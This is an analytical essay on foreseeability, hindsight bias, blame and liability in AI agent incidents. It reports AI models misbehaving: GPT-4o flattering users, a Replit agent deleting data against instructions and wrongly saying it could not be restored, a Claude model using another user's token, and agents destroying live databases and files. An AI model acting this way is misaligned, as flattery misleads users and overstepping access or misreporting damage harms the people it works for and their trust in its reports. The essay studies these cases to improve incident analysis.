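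### A procedure for estimating foreseeability

Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole. It combines the methods with the best evidence and takes five steps.

1. **Fix the decision and its date.** "The firm was careless with its keys" has no date, so nobody can say what the firm knew at the time. "On 3 March the firm saved a live key in the project folder" does.

2. **Collect only documents dated earlier.** These include settings pages, test results, messages, product documentation and news reports of similar incidents. Web pages change after an accident, so the analyst should look for archived copies. Later fixes and apologies stay out of the file. If the only account of an earlier test is in a company's statement from after the incident, the analyst can use the test result but should leave out the company's opinion of it.

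3. **List the warnings together with the false alarms of the same period.** A warning is strong evidence only if people seldom gave one when nothing was wrong. If the coding platform showed the same red banner before every command, the banner before the deletion told the engineer almost nothing. This step is easy to skip, and even judges neglect how common a problem is. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a test in which more than 40% of 160 federal judges thought an accident was over 75% likely to be due to negligence, when the correct answer was about 8%.

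4. **Have someone unaware of the outcome estimate the risk.** This person gets the file from the previous two steps and gives a probability for the particular harm and another for any serious harm. Being asked at all is a hint that something went wrong, so it helps to mix the file with two or three from jobs that ended well. The analyst is poorly placed to do this alone. Gordon cites a 1981 study in which a longer description of an event produced more hindsight bias, and an analyst may have spent a week reading the log.

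5. **Compare.** The analyst writes down an estimate before seeing the reviewer's. If the analyst's is much higher, hindsight is a likely reason, and the reviewer's is the safer one to use.

An analyst still has to weigh the final figure against the cost of each precaution, as in the flood study. Suppose, using invented sums throughout, that losing the bookings costs the cottage firm $50,000 and that approving every command in a clean-up job takes $200 of the engineer's time. At a risk of 1 in 500, the expected loss is $100 a job, so approvals cost more than they save. At the commentator's 1 in 5, the expected loss is $10,000, and switching approvals off looks absurd. Moving the live key out of the folder would have cost perhaps $10 and was worth doing at either risk. Criticism of the firm over the key is therefore much easier to justify than criticism of the engineer over the approvals.

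People who agree on the risk may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which Wittlin argues is a separate judgement. Readers who value a customer's privacy above an engineer's time can agree that the risk is 1 in 500 and still want approvals left on.

### The GPT-4o update

Few companies publish what they knew before a decision that went badly. OpenAI did so in May 2025, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. GPT-4o was deployed in ChatGPT as a chat model, not an agent, so the harm came from what it wrote. But developers of agents make the same kind of release decision every few weeks.

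The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day, so the decision date is 24 April at the latest. OpenAI made a separate decision to leave the update running over the weekend, when it had more information because users were complaining. It changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Criticism that OpenAI was slow applies to this second decision, and the evidence below has little bearing on it.

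OpenAI's account is from 2 May, so it is a later document about earlier tests. It also contains judgements made in hindsight. OpenAI calls the release "the wrong call" and writes that its testers' comments "were hinting at something important". Those sentences stay out of the file. The facts that go in are these:

| What OpenAI had before release | How it looked at the time | What it could show about flattery |
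|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of the model's behaviour | Generally good | Little, because none of the release tests measured flattery |
| A trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version | Little, because people may also like being flattered |
| Hands-on checks by expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about tone and style | Depends on how often testers said this about harmless updates |
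| A new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | A useful way to learn from users | A reason to test for flattery |

Two public documents also belong in the reconstruction. In February 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people sometimes prefer a convincing answer that agrees with them to a correct one. A model trained on users' ratings could be expected to learn to give such answers.

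The testers' comments got most of the attention afterwards because they look like a warning that the company overrode. Their strength as a warning depends on how often testers had said similar things about earlier updates, which OpenAI did not publish. It had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. If testers had called most of those slightly off as well, their comments were weak evidence of a problem with this one.

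Suppose, using invented figures, that one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers say something feels off about 80% of the faulty ones. If they also say it about 40% of the sound ones, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the comment raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 18%. If they say it about only 5% of the sound ones, the ratio is 16 and the chance rises to 64%. Releasing the update might be reasonable in the first case but would be reckless in the second. The actual testers also did not name flattery as the problem, so their comments were stronger evidence of some fault than of this particular one.

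The episode is now so famous that it is hard to find someone who can make an unbiased estimate. An analyst could disguise it as an update to another company's customer service bot and mix it with updates that went well. OpenAI could have got better estimates in the week of the release by asking staff who had not followed the complaints.

Without such an estimate, a fair verdict has to be tentative. A public embarrassment and a withdrawal within four days probably looked unlikely on 24 April, but the general risk was foreseeable without hindsight. OpenAI had told its models not to flatter people, had added a training signal that could reward flattery, and had no release test that measured it. Criticizing OpenAI on those grounds would have been just as sound if the update had turned out well, which makes this criticism more useful than the complaint that OpenAI ignored its testers.

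### What was public before the PocketOS deletion

The same procedure gives a more mixed answer for PocketOS, whose agent found a key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database on 24 April 2026. The answer depends on what a competent small software company could have learned before that day.

The best-known warning was the Replit deletion of July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur and investor, was more than a week into a public trial of Replit's coding agent and had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The agent then told him, wrongly, that the deleted data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the platform would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

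Anyone who followed the Replit story knew that an agent could destroy live data and that a written instruction might not stop it. But the remedy it suggested was to keep test and live systems apart, and PocketOS had a separate test environment. The story was a warning about the harm, but not about how PocketOS's agent would cause it.

The route had appeared in a less widely read document, a system card, which developers publish with each major model to describe how it behaved in testing. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reported that the model was sometimes too eager in coding work and took risky steps without asking. In one example, it could not log in to GitHub, a site for storing code, so it searched for another user's access token and used it. This is close to what happened at PocketOS eleven weeks later.

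An analyst judging whether PocketOS had fair warning needs to consider the false alarms too. System cards describe many kinds of misbehaviour, most of which any one customer will never see, and an example shows that something can happen, but not how often. Developers were by then running coding agents all day, mostly without losing a database. A reviewer who had only the system card and the Replit story might well have put the risk for a single routine task far below 1%. The risk over a year of such tasks would be much higher, so the analyst should say which risk they mean.

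What PocketOS could have known about the token is less clear. A competent engineer who had read the card would have kept live keys away from the agent. But if Railway's unclear steps for creating tokens led PocketOS to believe this one could only change web domains, leaving it in a file would have looked like a small risk.

The loss of the backups was easier to foresee, and foreseeing it required no knowledge of AI. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, so an employee's mistaken command could have done the same damage. PocketOS's most recent usable copy elsewhere was three months old. If an archived version of the page shows that the warning was there before 24 April, the lack of a recent copy elsewhere is the best-supported criticism of PocketOS's preparations.

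## Dividing responsibility among model, developer, platform and user

Anthropic, Railway and PocketOS could each have foreseen part of what happened in April 2026, but how much responsibility each one bears is a separate question. Most readers answer it by intuition, as will an analyst without a method, so it helps to know which way those intuitions lean.

### How people assign blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave participants short stories in which a widely used AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts after dealing with a user, costing the bank and its clients millions of dollars. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the losses. They rated each party separately, so the ratings did not have to add up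 to 100.

In the first of five studies, Brown only asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI works out for itself that hacking would achieve this. The 50 participants blamed the AI more than Brown, with average ratings of 78 and 45. They also rated the AI as better able to foresee the losses (68 versus 38). Of their explanations for their ratings, 26% mentioned intentions or foreseeability, 20% autonomy, and 18% the breaking of a rule.

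The second study varied which decisions Brown made and which the AI made, with about 54 people reading each version. When Brown ordered the hacking, readers rated him 87 and the AI 47. When he set only the harmless goal, they rated him 50 and the AI 74. In the last version, Brown set no task. He told the AI about his political projects and his hope of funding a campaign, and the AI decided on its own that money would increase its influence. The ratings hardly changed, at 49 for Brown and 73 for the AI. People evidently care much more about whether the user ordered the harmful act than about whether the user asked for anything.

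For the third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave Brown the instruction and he did the hacking. Together with the second study, this gives a blame rating for a human and an AI in each role:

| Role in the story | Blame if a human filled it | Blame if an AI filled it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Carried out the order to hack | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
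| Chose hacking as the way to get it | 94 | 74 |

The human got 20 to 40 points more than the AI for the same part in the crime. The two studies recruited their participants separately, so differences between the groups may account for some of the gap. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free than a person to refuse an order.

The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In one version, Brown asks the AI only for money, then goes shopping and leaves it unsupervised. The developer has skipped security tests that, according to experts, could have revealed the problem. Participants blamed the developer most (82), then the AI (68), then Brown (36). In the other version, Brown orders the hacking. The developer has seen in testing that the AI can suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants blamed Brown most (88), then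 the developer (78), then the AI (49).

Participants thought a developer that had seen the danger could foresee the losses much better than one that had not run the tests (81 against 62), but they blamed the two about equally. This suggests that skipping tests does little to reduce the blame a developer receives, although Brown's behaviour also differed between the versions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of testing.

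Carro and Lagnado conclude that bringing in a developer lowers the blame on the user but not on the AI. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The rating for Brown, the user, fell from 50 in the second study to 36 in the fourth, while the AI's fell from 74 to 68. Only Brown's fall was statistically significant, and barely so (p = 0.044). The difference between the two falls was not significant. The fourth study also left out Brown's political campaign, which the second had mentioned. In the first study, which left it out too, Brown's rating was 45, and a drop from 45 to 36 between groups of this size could easily be chance.

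The fifth study produced a larger drop in Brown's rating. It described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, participants gave the tool 79, the model 70 and Brown 28. Even compared with his 45 in the first study, that drop is unlikely to be due to chance. When he had ordered the hacking, the split made little difference, and he got 93. An article that describes an agent as a set of named components may therefore lead readers to blame the user less, even if it adds no new facts about what the user did.

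These studies leave out much of what an incident analyst needs. No story included a platform, and nobody told participants which company had built the agentic tool. The hacking was a deliberate crime, whereas the agent in the cottage firm's case destroyed data through a mistaken guess. The stories also gave every relevant fact, while news readers have to guess at most of them. And since every story ended in the same kind of harm, the ratings can't show whether learning of a harm shifts blame from one party to another.

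### What a bad outcome does to the division of blame

The outcome bias experiments mostly asked about a single decision-maker, so they don't show how people divide responsibility among several parties. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) describes an earlier study that comes closer. People in that study tended to split responsibility between the human and the AI after a good result, but to assign it all to one of them after a bad result, though not consistently to either.

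That fits the habit of naming a single culprit in a headline, but applying it to a deleted database is an inference. Researchers could test it directly by giving all readers the same story about an agent that uses a stray key. Half would learn that the key opened the live database, and half that it opened a second test copy. All of them would then rate how responsible the developer, both platforms and the user were.

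People may also correct the wrong thing after a failure. Parakh and Feigh had 26 video game players command a fleet in a naval game, with one AI adviser for attack and another for defence. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, the player decided how to use five aircraft. The effect of each decision depended on later ones, so players who lost had to work out which decision and which adviser had been at fault, and they often failed. They changed their play more after bad games than after good ones, tended to blame one adviser for a loss, and made changes that had little to do with why they lost.

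The sample is small, and the players' own skill helped determine which games went badly. The quality of the advice also varied with difficulty, since the advisers were poorly trained in the easy games and well trained in the others. Still, the cottage firm has a harder version of the same problem, because months may pass between someone saving the key and the deletion. The firm could easily switch to another model and leave the key in the folder.

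César Hidalgo has proposed that "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." His team ran dozens of experiments in which thousands of Americans judged scenarios such as an excavator accidentally digging up a grave, with either a person or a machine responsible. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo describes a statistical model of the results that predicts how wrong people thought an action was from how harmful and how intentional they thought it was. Perceived wrongness depended almost entirely on harm when a machine was responsible, but on harm multiplied by intention when a person was, so a harmful accident caused by a person scored fairly low.

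If so, people would judge an agent more harshly than an engineer for the same accidental deletion. But the model compares scenarios that raters found more or less harmful, whereas Baron and Hershey compared judgments of the same decision, to perform a bypass operation, when it turned out well or badly.

Later results only partly support the idea that people judge machines by outcomes and humans by intentions. In Carro and Lagnado's second study, the bank's losses were the same in every version, yet participants rated the AI's blame at 47 when it followed an order and 74 when it chose the crime itself. If they had judged it by outcomes alone, the two ratings would have been the same. People don't judge humans by intentions alone either. Brown meant no harm when he asked for money but still received blame ratings of 45 or 50, and participants in the older accident studies blamed a driver more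 when the damage was worse. Carro and Lagnado also cite work by Stuart and Kneer in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same farming decision.

Some of this conflict may come from comparing accidents with deliberate acts. People judged the human more harshly than the machine in the hacking case, which was deliberate. Hidalgo found that people judged machines more harshly in accidents, especially when someone was physically hurt. Most agent incidents are accidents, so Hidalgo's finding is probably the better guide to them, although lost bookings may provoke less anger than an injury.

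### The human nearest to the failure

Companies and courts often blame a person, whatever the public thinks of the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. She compares the human operator, who absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and its makers, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

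One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, then stalled the aircraft. Public discussion was more about pilot error than about how automation had left the pilots so unprepared.

The best-known example from driving is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber test car hit in Arizona in 2018. US accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and for doing too little about inattentive safety drivers. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but not the company. The case only partly fits Elish's idea of a crumple zone, a person who takes more blame than their control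 over events justifies, because the driver really had neglected the job.

Experiments on automated driving disagree about whether people blame the human or the automated system more. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2020 that people blamed the car less than the human when the two shared control and both made mistakes. Carro and Lagnado cite two later studies, from 2021 and 2025, in which people blamed the automated system more. Awad worked on all three studies, so the conflicting results do not come from rival research groups. The results probably depend on details of the scenario, including whether the human made a visible mistake.

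The story in which Brown goes shopping is close to a crumple-zone situation. The developer claims that users are supposed to watch the AI continuously, and Brown did not. Participants still blamed him least, but they had also read that the developer skipped its tests. The public seldom learns this kind of fact in the first days after an incident, and without it the absent user might look much worse.

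Approval screens can create crumple zones too. Suppose the cottage firm's engineer had left approvals on and clicked "yes" to a command that identified the database only by a long string of letters and numbers. The coding platform could point out that a human had approved the deletion. Before accepting that defence, an analyst should find out what the screen showed and how many harmless requests the engineer had already confirmed that day. If a competent person could not have spotted the danger from the screen, the approval should shift little responsibility to the engineer.

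### The Swedish television season

In October 2026 the Swedish channel TV4 postponed the second season of the reality competition *The Challenge Sverige* about five weeks before its scheduled premiere, after the finished cut was deleted. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the whole project. TV4 denies this, so an analyst should record it as a disputed report and not as an agent incident.

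The first headlines overstated the evidence. On the morning of 14 October, the headline of Örn's *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (2026) presented the deletion by an agent as fact, although TV4 had confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and did not know of any AI involvement. That afternoon, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) put the claim as a question. By the end of the day, TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, had attributed the loss to a human factor and called the failed backup the big problem, as Landymore reported in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (2026).

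The AI version continued to circulate after that answer. In *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, Prada (2026) gave TV4's explanation directly under the headline, then wrote that an AI agent had deleted the season. Familiarity with an earlier case may have made this easier to believe, since Prada began with one, apparently PocketOS, and wrote that it had "happened again". Utley (2026) published *An Entire Season Of The Challenge Reportedly Got Deleted By AI* two days after Lindqvist's comments. Some reports led with the denial, including C21Media's *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay*.

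TV4's account also changed. Lindqvist first said that this was not an AI agent acting independently, and that most production companies now use AI in their work. Landymore pointed out that this did not rule AI out. The statement would still be true if an employee had told an AI tool to clear the wrong folder. Five days after the first reports, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4 had investigated and found human error with no AI involved. This denial is firmer, but TV4 has an interest in the answer.

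If Aftonbladet's sources are right, somebody at Mastiff gave an agent access to the server that held the finished cut. To judge that decision, an analyst would need to know the agent's task and whether it required permission to delete files. The phrase "Deleted by AI" omits both the decision and the information needed to judge it.

The criticism of the backup holds whether an agent or an employee deleted the season, because a working backup would have saved it either way, and Lindqvist confirmed that Mastiff's did not work. The raw footage survives, so editors can cut the season again. Whether AI was involved matters for the narrower question of whether production companies need new limits on agents.

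### Amazon's reply about Kiro

Amazon accepts that an AI agent was involved in an interruption at its cloud business, AWS, but disputes that the agent caused it. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption had lasted 13 hours the previous December. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's four sources said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system. Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

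Amazon replied in a public post that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption had affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had contacted Amazon about it. Amazon argued in the post that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon calling the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

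Both accounts can be true, since Kiro's output led to a deletion that the engineer's permissions made possible. Gizmodo conceded that a person could have made the same error but noted that an agent made this one. Amazon's argument doesn't include how often each makes such errors. To use invented figures, suppose that engineers with excessive permissions delete a live environment once in 100,000 changes, and that an agent with the same permissions does so once in 1,000. Either could then make the error, but it would be very misleading to call the agent's involvement a coincidence.

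Amazon's explanation also leaves unclear whether anyone approved the deletion. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Either an engineer approved the deletion, someone had switched the requests off, or the safeguard failed. GeekWire reports that one of the newspaper's sources said engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, which favours the second possibility. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, and only the third would be a fault in Kiro's approval system.

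In most incidents the user is a customer, so blaming "user error" moves responsibility away from the company that sells the agent. In this incident the user was an Amazon engineer using an Amazon agent on an Amazon service. Blaming user error clears the product, but Amazon also set the engineer's permissions.

One senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The employee made that judgement after the outages, so an analyst should treat it as a lead. A message from before December that warned about agents with broad permissions would be much better evidence that the outages were foreseeable.

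The Financial Times and Amazon also disagree about how many outages there were. The newspaper reported a second one involving AI tools, and Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS entirely false. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon was therefore denying only that the outage was in AWS, but a reader could easily think it was denying that there had been an outage at all. The basic facts of the December outage are well established, because Amazon also confirmed to Reuters that it had affected a cost-management feature.

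### What each side gains from its version

In both cases, the people giving an account had something to gain from it:

| Who | Their version | What they may gain if readers accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | An engineer had too many permissions | Kiro, which Amazon sells to customers, looks safe |
| Amazon employees who spoke to the press | Engineers gave an agent too much freedom | A stronger case against pressure to use Kiro |
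| TV4 | Human error, and a failed backup at the production company | Less criticism of AI in television, and of TV4 itself |
| News outlets | An AI agent did it | A more striking story |

The second row is based on a Gizmodo report that Amazon had pushed its staff to use Kiro when many engineers would have preferred other tools. The employees who spoke to the Financial Times may have had other motives, or may only have wanted to tell the truth.

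A party's motive makes its account weaker evidence, though not necessarily false, because the party would probably say the same thing either way. Amazon would want to call the outage user error whether or not Kiro was at fault, so the likelihood ratio of that statement is close to 1. Admissions that hurt the speaker are stronger evidence. Amazon admitted that an engineer's permissions were broader than expected, and Railway admitted that its steps for creating a token were unclear. Neither company had much reason to say so unless it was true, and an analyst can use both admissions to decide where to look next.

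### Questions for each party

Participants in the studies by Carro and Lagnado readily blamed the AI, but a model cannot pay compensation, so a finding against it still has to lead to the organisations that trained it, built it into a product and gave it access. Asking the same four questions of each of them makes it harder to stop at the party nearest the damage. For the cottage firm's deletion they might look like this:

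| Party | What did it control? | What did it know? | Which accepted practice might it have broken? | What could it change now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training and release | What its tests showed about failed logins | Warning customers about known behaviour | Publish how often the model works around a failed login |
| Coding platform | The approval settings | How often agents altered the wrong system with approvals off | A human check before irreversible actions | Warn the user when the agent picks up a key that nobody gave it |
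| Hosting platform | What each key could do | How often customers deleted data by mistake | Offering keys with limited powers | Ask the account's owner to confirm a mass deletion |
| Cottage firm | Its keys, backups and procedures | Whether the agent could search the folder | Keeping live keys away from test work | Back up the bookings every night |
| Engineer | The wording of the task and the approval switch | That a dozen earlier jobs had gone well | Following the firm's written procedure | Name the database in every task |

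The engineer has a separate row because the firm and the engineer controlled different things. An analyst who groups them together under "user" can easily blame an employee for a procedure that a manager wrote.

A party that touched the system should count as having had control only if it could have prevented the harm by itself, with the time and information it had. The engineer could have left approvals on but could not have narrowed the permissions of the hosting platform's keys.

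Answering the question about knowledge requires the dated documents from the foreseeability procedure. The question should also cover what a party would have known with reasonable checks, because otherwise a developer could avoid criticism by never testing its model.

An analyst can judge a decision against an accepted practice only if the practice is older than the decision. IMDA's advice to put a human checkpoint before permanent deletion dates from January 2026. An analyst can cite it against a company whose agent deleted data that April, but not against Amazon for an outage the previous December. To fault Amazon, the analyst would need an internal rule or an industry standard that predates the outage.

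A company's practice before an incident can be good evidence of its responsibility. Before the PocketOS deletion, Railway already delayed deletions that people made through its dashboard, but not those requested by software. It had therefore already decided that a delay was worth having in one case, and this counts against it more than the delay it added afterwards. Railway could reply that a person is more likely than a program to delete something by accident. That was reasonable when programs did only what their authors had written, but it became less so as customers began to use agents.

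A useful change made after an incident is not evidence of who was to blame. For example, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems after the Kiro outage, and this may be a sensible precaution whichever account of the outage is right.

Analysts should assess each party's responsibility separately rather than divide it into percentages. In the shopping story, the average blame ratings for the developer, the AI and Brown add up to 186 out of a possible 300. The total can reasonably exceed 100 because several parties can each have failed to take a precaution that would have prevented the whole loss. If their responsibility had to add up to 100%, new evidence of the developer's fault would make the user look more careful, even though the user's actions were the same.

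### Negligence and strict liability

Courts have two main ways to decide who pays for a harm. Under negligence, a person or company pays if it failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused the damage. Under strict liability, it pays even if it took reasonable care. Many countries apply strict liability to people who keep dangerous animals and to manufacturers whose defective products injure someone, though the details differ.

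Negligence depends on foreseeability because nobody can take reasonable care against a danger they had no reason to expect. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947. A party is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of taking a precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. *P* must be the probability as it would have seemed beforehand. Courts do not apply the formula mechanically, but it shows how hindsight bias can distort judgments of negligence by inflating *P*.

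In the cottage firm's case, *P* × *L* was $100 a job and approving every command cost $200, so leaving approvals off was not negligent by this formula. On average, hindsight doubled Fischhoff's students' estimate of the odds. A judge with the same bias would put *P* × *L* at about $200, equal to the cost of the approvals, and would see a clearly reasonable decision as borderline.

Strict liability avoids this calculation. If the law made the coding platform strictly liable for deletions by its agent, the cottage firm would have to prove that the agent caused the loss, but not that anyone should have foreseen it. This is one of the better arguments for strict liability in agent incidents. The results of the flood study suggest that a platform may lose a negligence case even if it takes every sensible precaution. Under strict liability the platform would still pay, but it could predict and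 insure against the loss, and nobody would have to call it careless.

Strict liability also helps injured people who cannot see the company's records, because they do not have to prove carelessness. Carro and Lagnado note that scholars and policymakers expect it to be very hard to prove what caused an AI-related harm, because so many parties contribute to each system. Proving carelessness as well is even harder when the defendant holds the logs and test results. Strict liability also gives a company a reason to look for unknown dangers, since it must pay for every loss, whereas under negligence it may prefer not to find them.

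The main objection to holding one party strictly liable is that it can make the others careless, even though several parties could have prevented most agent incidents. If the coding platform always paid, the cottage firm would have less reason to move its live key or keep backups. Courts can reduce this problem by cutting a careless claimant's compensation, but then they have to judge the claimant's foresight after the event, which reintroduces hindsight bias. Choosing which company to make liable is also difficult. A developer whose model runs inside thousands of products cannot inspect each customer's permissions, and a small platform might not survive one large claim. Either might raise its prices or withdraw a useful product.

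A strict liability rule can still depend on foreseeability because of how it defines a defect. Claimants under product liability law usually have to prove that the product was defective, and a court may decide that partly by asking what dangers the maker could have designed against. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets countries keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge of the time. It also excludes claims by businesses and claims for data used professionally, so the cottage firm could not use it to recover the cost of its lost bookings.

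The case for strict liability is strongest when the victim is an outsider, such as a holidaymaker whose personal details an agent leaks. That person chose neither the agent nor its permissions and could not have taken any precaution. The case is weaker between the cottage firm and its suppliers, because each could have prevented the loss cheaply and they could agree in a contract who would bear it. Either way, a payment under strict liability is not evidence that the company decided badly. An analyst who reads that a platform has compensated its customers should check which rule applied before treating the payment as a finding of fault.

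## Choosing which incidents to learn from

An analyst can treat every party in an incident fairly and still learn the wrong lesson, because people usually choose which incidents to study by their outcomes. The cottage firm's lost records might make the news, but nobody would report on the second firm, where the same agent had the same task, settings and stray key but the test password still worked. A researcher who relied on a collection of incidents built from news reports would learn only about the first firm's job.

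### How public databases find their cases

The OECD's incident monitor searches reputable news media for reports of AI-related harm, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The AI Incident Database also takes submissions from the public, and ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more. The AIAAIC Repository defines an incident as an event that "becomes public".

Before an agent's mistake gets into one of these collections, somebody has to notice it, connect it with AI and be willing to talk about it. Usually a journalist has to find it interesting too. Serious harm makes each of these steps more likely. A firm that restores a deleted folder from last night's backup, for example, has little reason to tell anyone.

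The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, and the OECD's monitor also covers hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. But somebody still has to report near misses, and people disagree about whether the law should require companies to do so. Mature high-risk industries look for them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Small harms that recur are also easy to miss. If a thousand agents each destroyed an hour of somebody's work, the total loss would be large, but no newspaper would cover any single case.

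Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They accepted the criticism that the database's reliance on the media limits what people can learn from it about technical failures, and used it to study how companies, victims and lawmakers respond to failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite work that compares the risks developers expect with the harms in public databases. When the two differ, the databases can't show whether developers overlooked a risk or journalists found that kind of harm unusually interesting.

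Lists made for a particular purpose have the same limit. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells data security products, so it has a reason to make the problem look large, but even a disinterested compiler's list would contain only runs that ended badly. Such a list can show many of the ways agents cause damage, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

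### What made 48,000 deleted files a story

On 25 September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported a developer's claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar published a second article two days later, Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026). InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of that second article, explains how the deletion happened.

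The developer was working on software for analysing historical stock option data. He asked the agent to copy some files, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven tasks went well. The last was to rebuild a test environment containing 614 folders that were pointers to the live files. While clearing out the environment, the agent followed the pointers and deleted what it found there. It deleted about 55,550 files, of which about 7,300 were meant to be deleted.

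The details that made this a good story are mostly not the ones an analyst needs:

| Detail | In the headlines? | Value to an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| 48,218 files | Yes | Low: it depends on how many files the pointers happened to lead to |
| 103 seconds | Yes | Low: an ordinary script can delete files just as fast, though the speed does show that a person had little time to step in |
| "I broke something" | Yes | Low: the agent wrote it after the damage |
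| 614 pointers to live files | No | High: they explain how a clean-up of test files reached the originals |
| Ten earlier tasks without trouble | No | High: they are runs to compare with the one that failed |
| Git history deleted with the files | No | High: a version history stored beside the files is no backup |

Other headlines attract readers in similar ways. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* quotes the agent's reply, "Sorry, typo". The same site's story about the 700 GB home directory stands out for the directory's size and the irony that the developer was testing safeguards against deletion.

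All four of these headlines name Claude. Claude models may delete more files than their rivals do, or more developers may simply use them for this kind of work. Readers can't tell which from the headlines, because they leave out how many jobs each company's models did without trouble.

The outcome also shaped the verdict on the developer. His post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days, and a bot's summary of them concluded that he had ignored basic good practice. TechRadar's subtitle called it "a classic case of FAFO", slang for taking a foolish risk and getting the obvious result. If the pointers had led to a spare copy, the same working habits would have drawn no replies.

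Comparing the failed task with the ten uneventful ones is a better way to learn from the case. If the developer used the same permissions and instructions for all eleven, they can't explain why only the last task failed, although changing them might have prevented the failure. An analyst would want to know whether any earlier task had also cleared out a folder containing pointers. That might be hard to find out, because the whole account rests on one developer's post, which has since been deleted, and articles based on that post don't count as independent evidence.

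### Lucky escapes that look like successes

People could learn from near misses with less harm than from disasters, but they often fail to recognise them. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of an unmanned space mission who had left a possible design fault uninvestigated. In one version the mission succeeded, in another the fault appeared and the mission survived only by luck, and in a third it failed. Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and rated both significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed.

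This is outcome bias again, but here the people who rated the lucky manager also had evidence against the decision. They knew that the fault was real, which people who read about a smooth mission did not know, and this made little difference to their ratings.

In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley had students operate a simulated Mars rover for payoffs that depended on its performance. All the students received the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group tended to take more risk and also felt that the risk was lower.

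The effect also appears in decisions about natural disasters. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people who read about a past near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance, whether they were members of the general public or had a particular interest in risk and disasters. In a second study, they asked people about evacuating before a hurricane and varied the stated probability of damage. Near-miss information still had a strong effect.

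In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people take more risk after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that did not occur. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls this a resilient near miss and contrasts it with a vulnerable one, which people see as a disaster that almost happened. For example, a cottage firm might describe the same morning's events as either "the agent tried a live key, and the database was unharmed" or "the agent sent a delete command to the live database, which refused it only because an employee had chosen the wrong setting by mistake".

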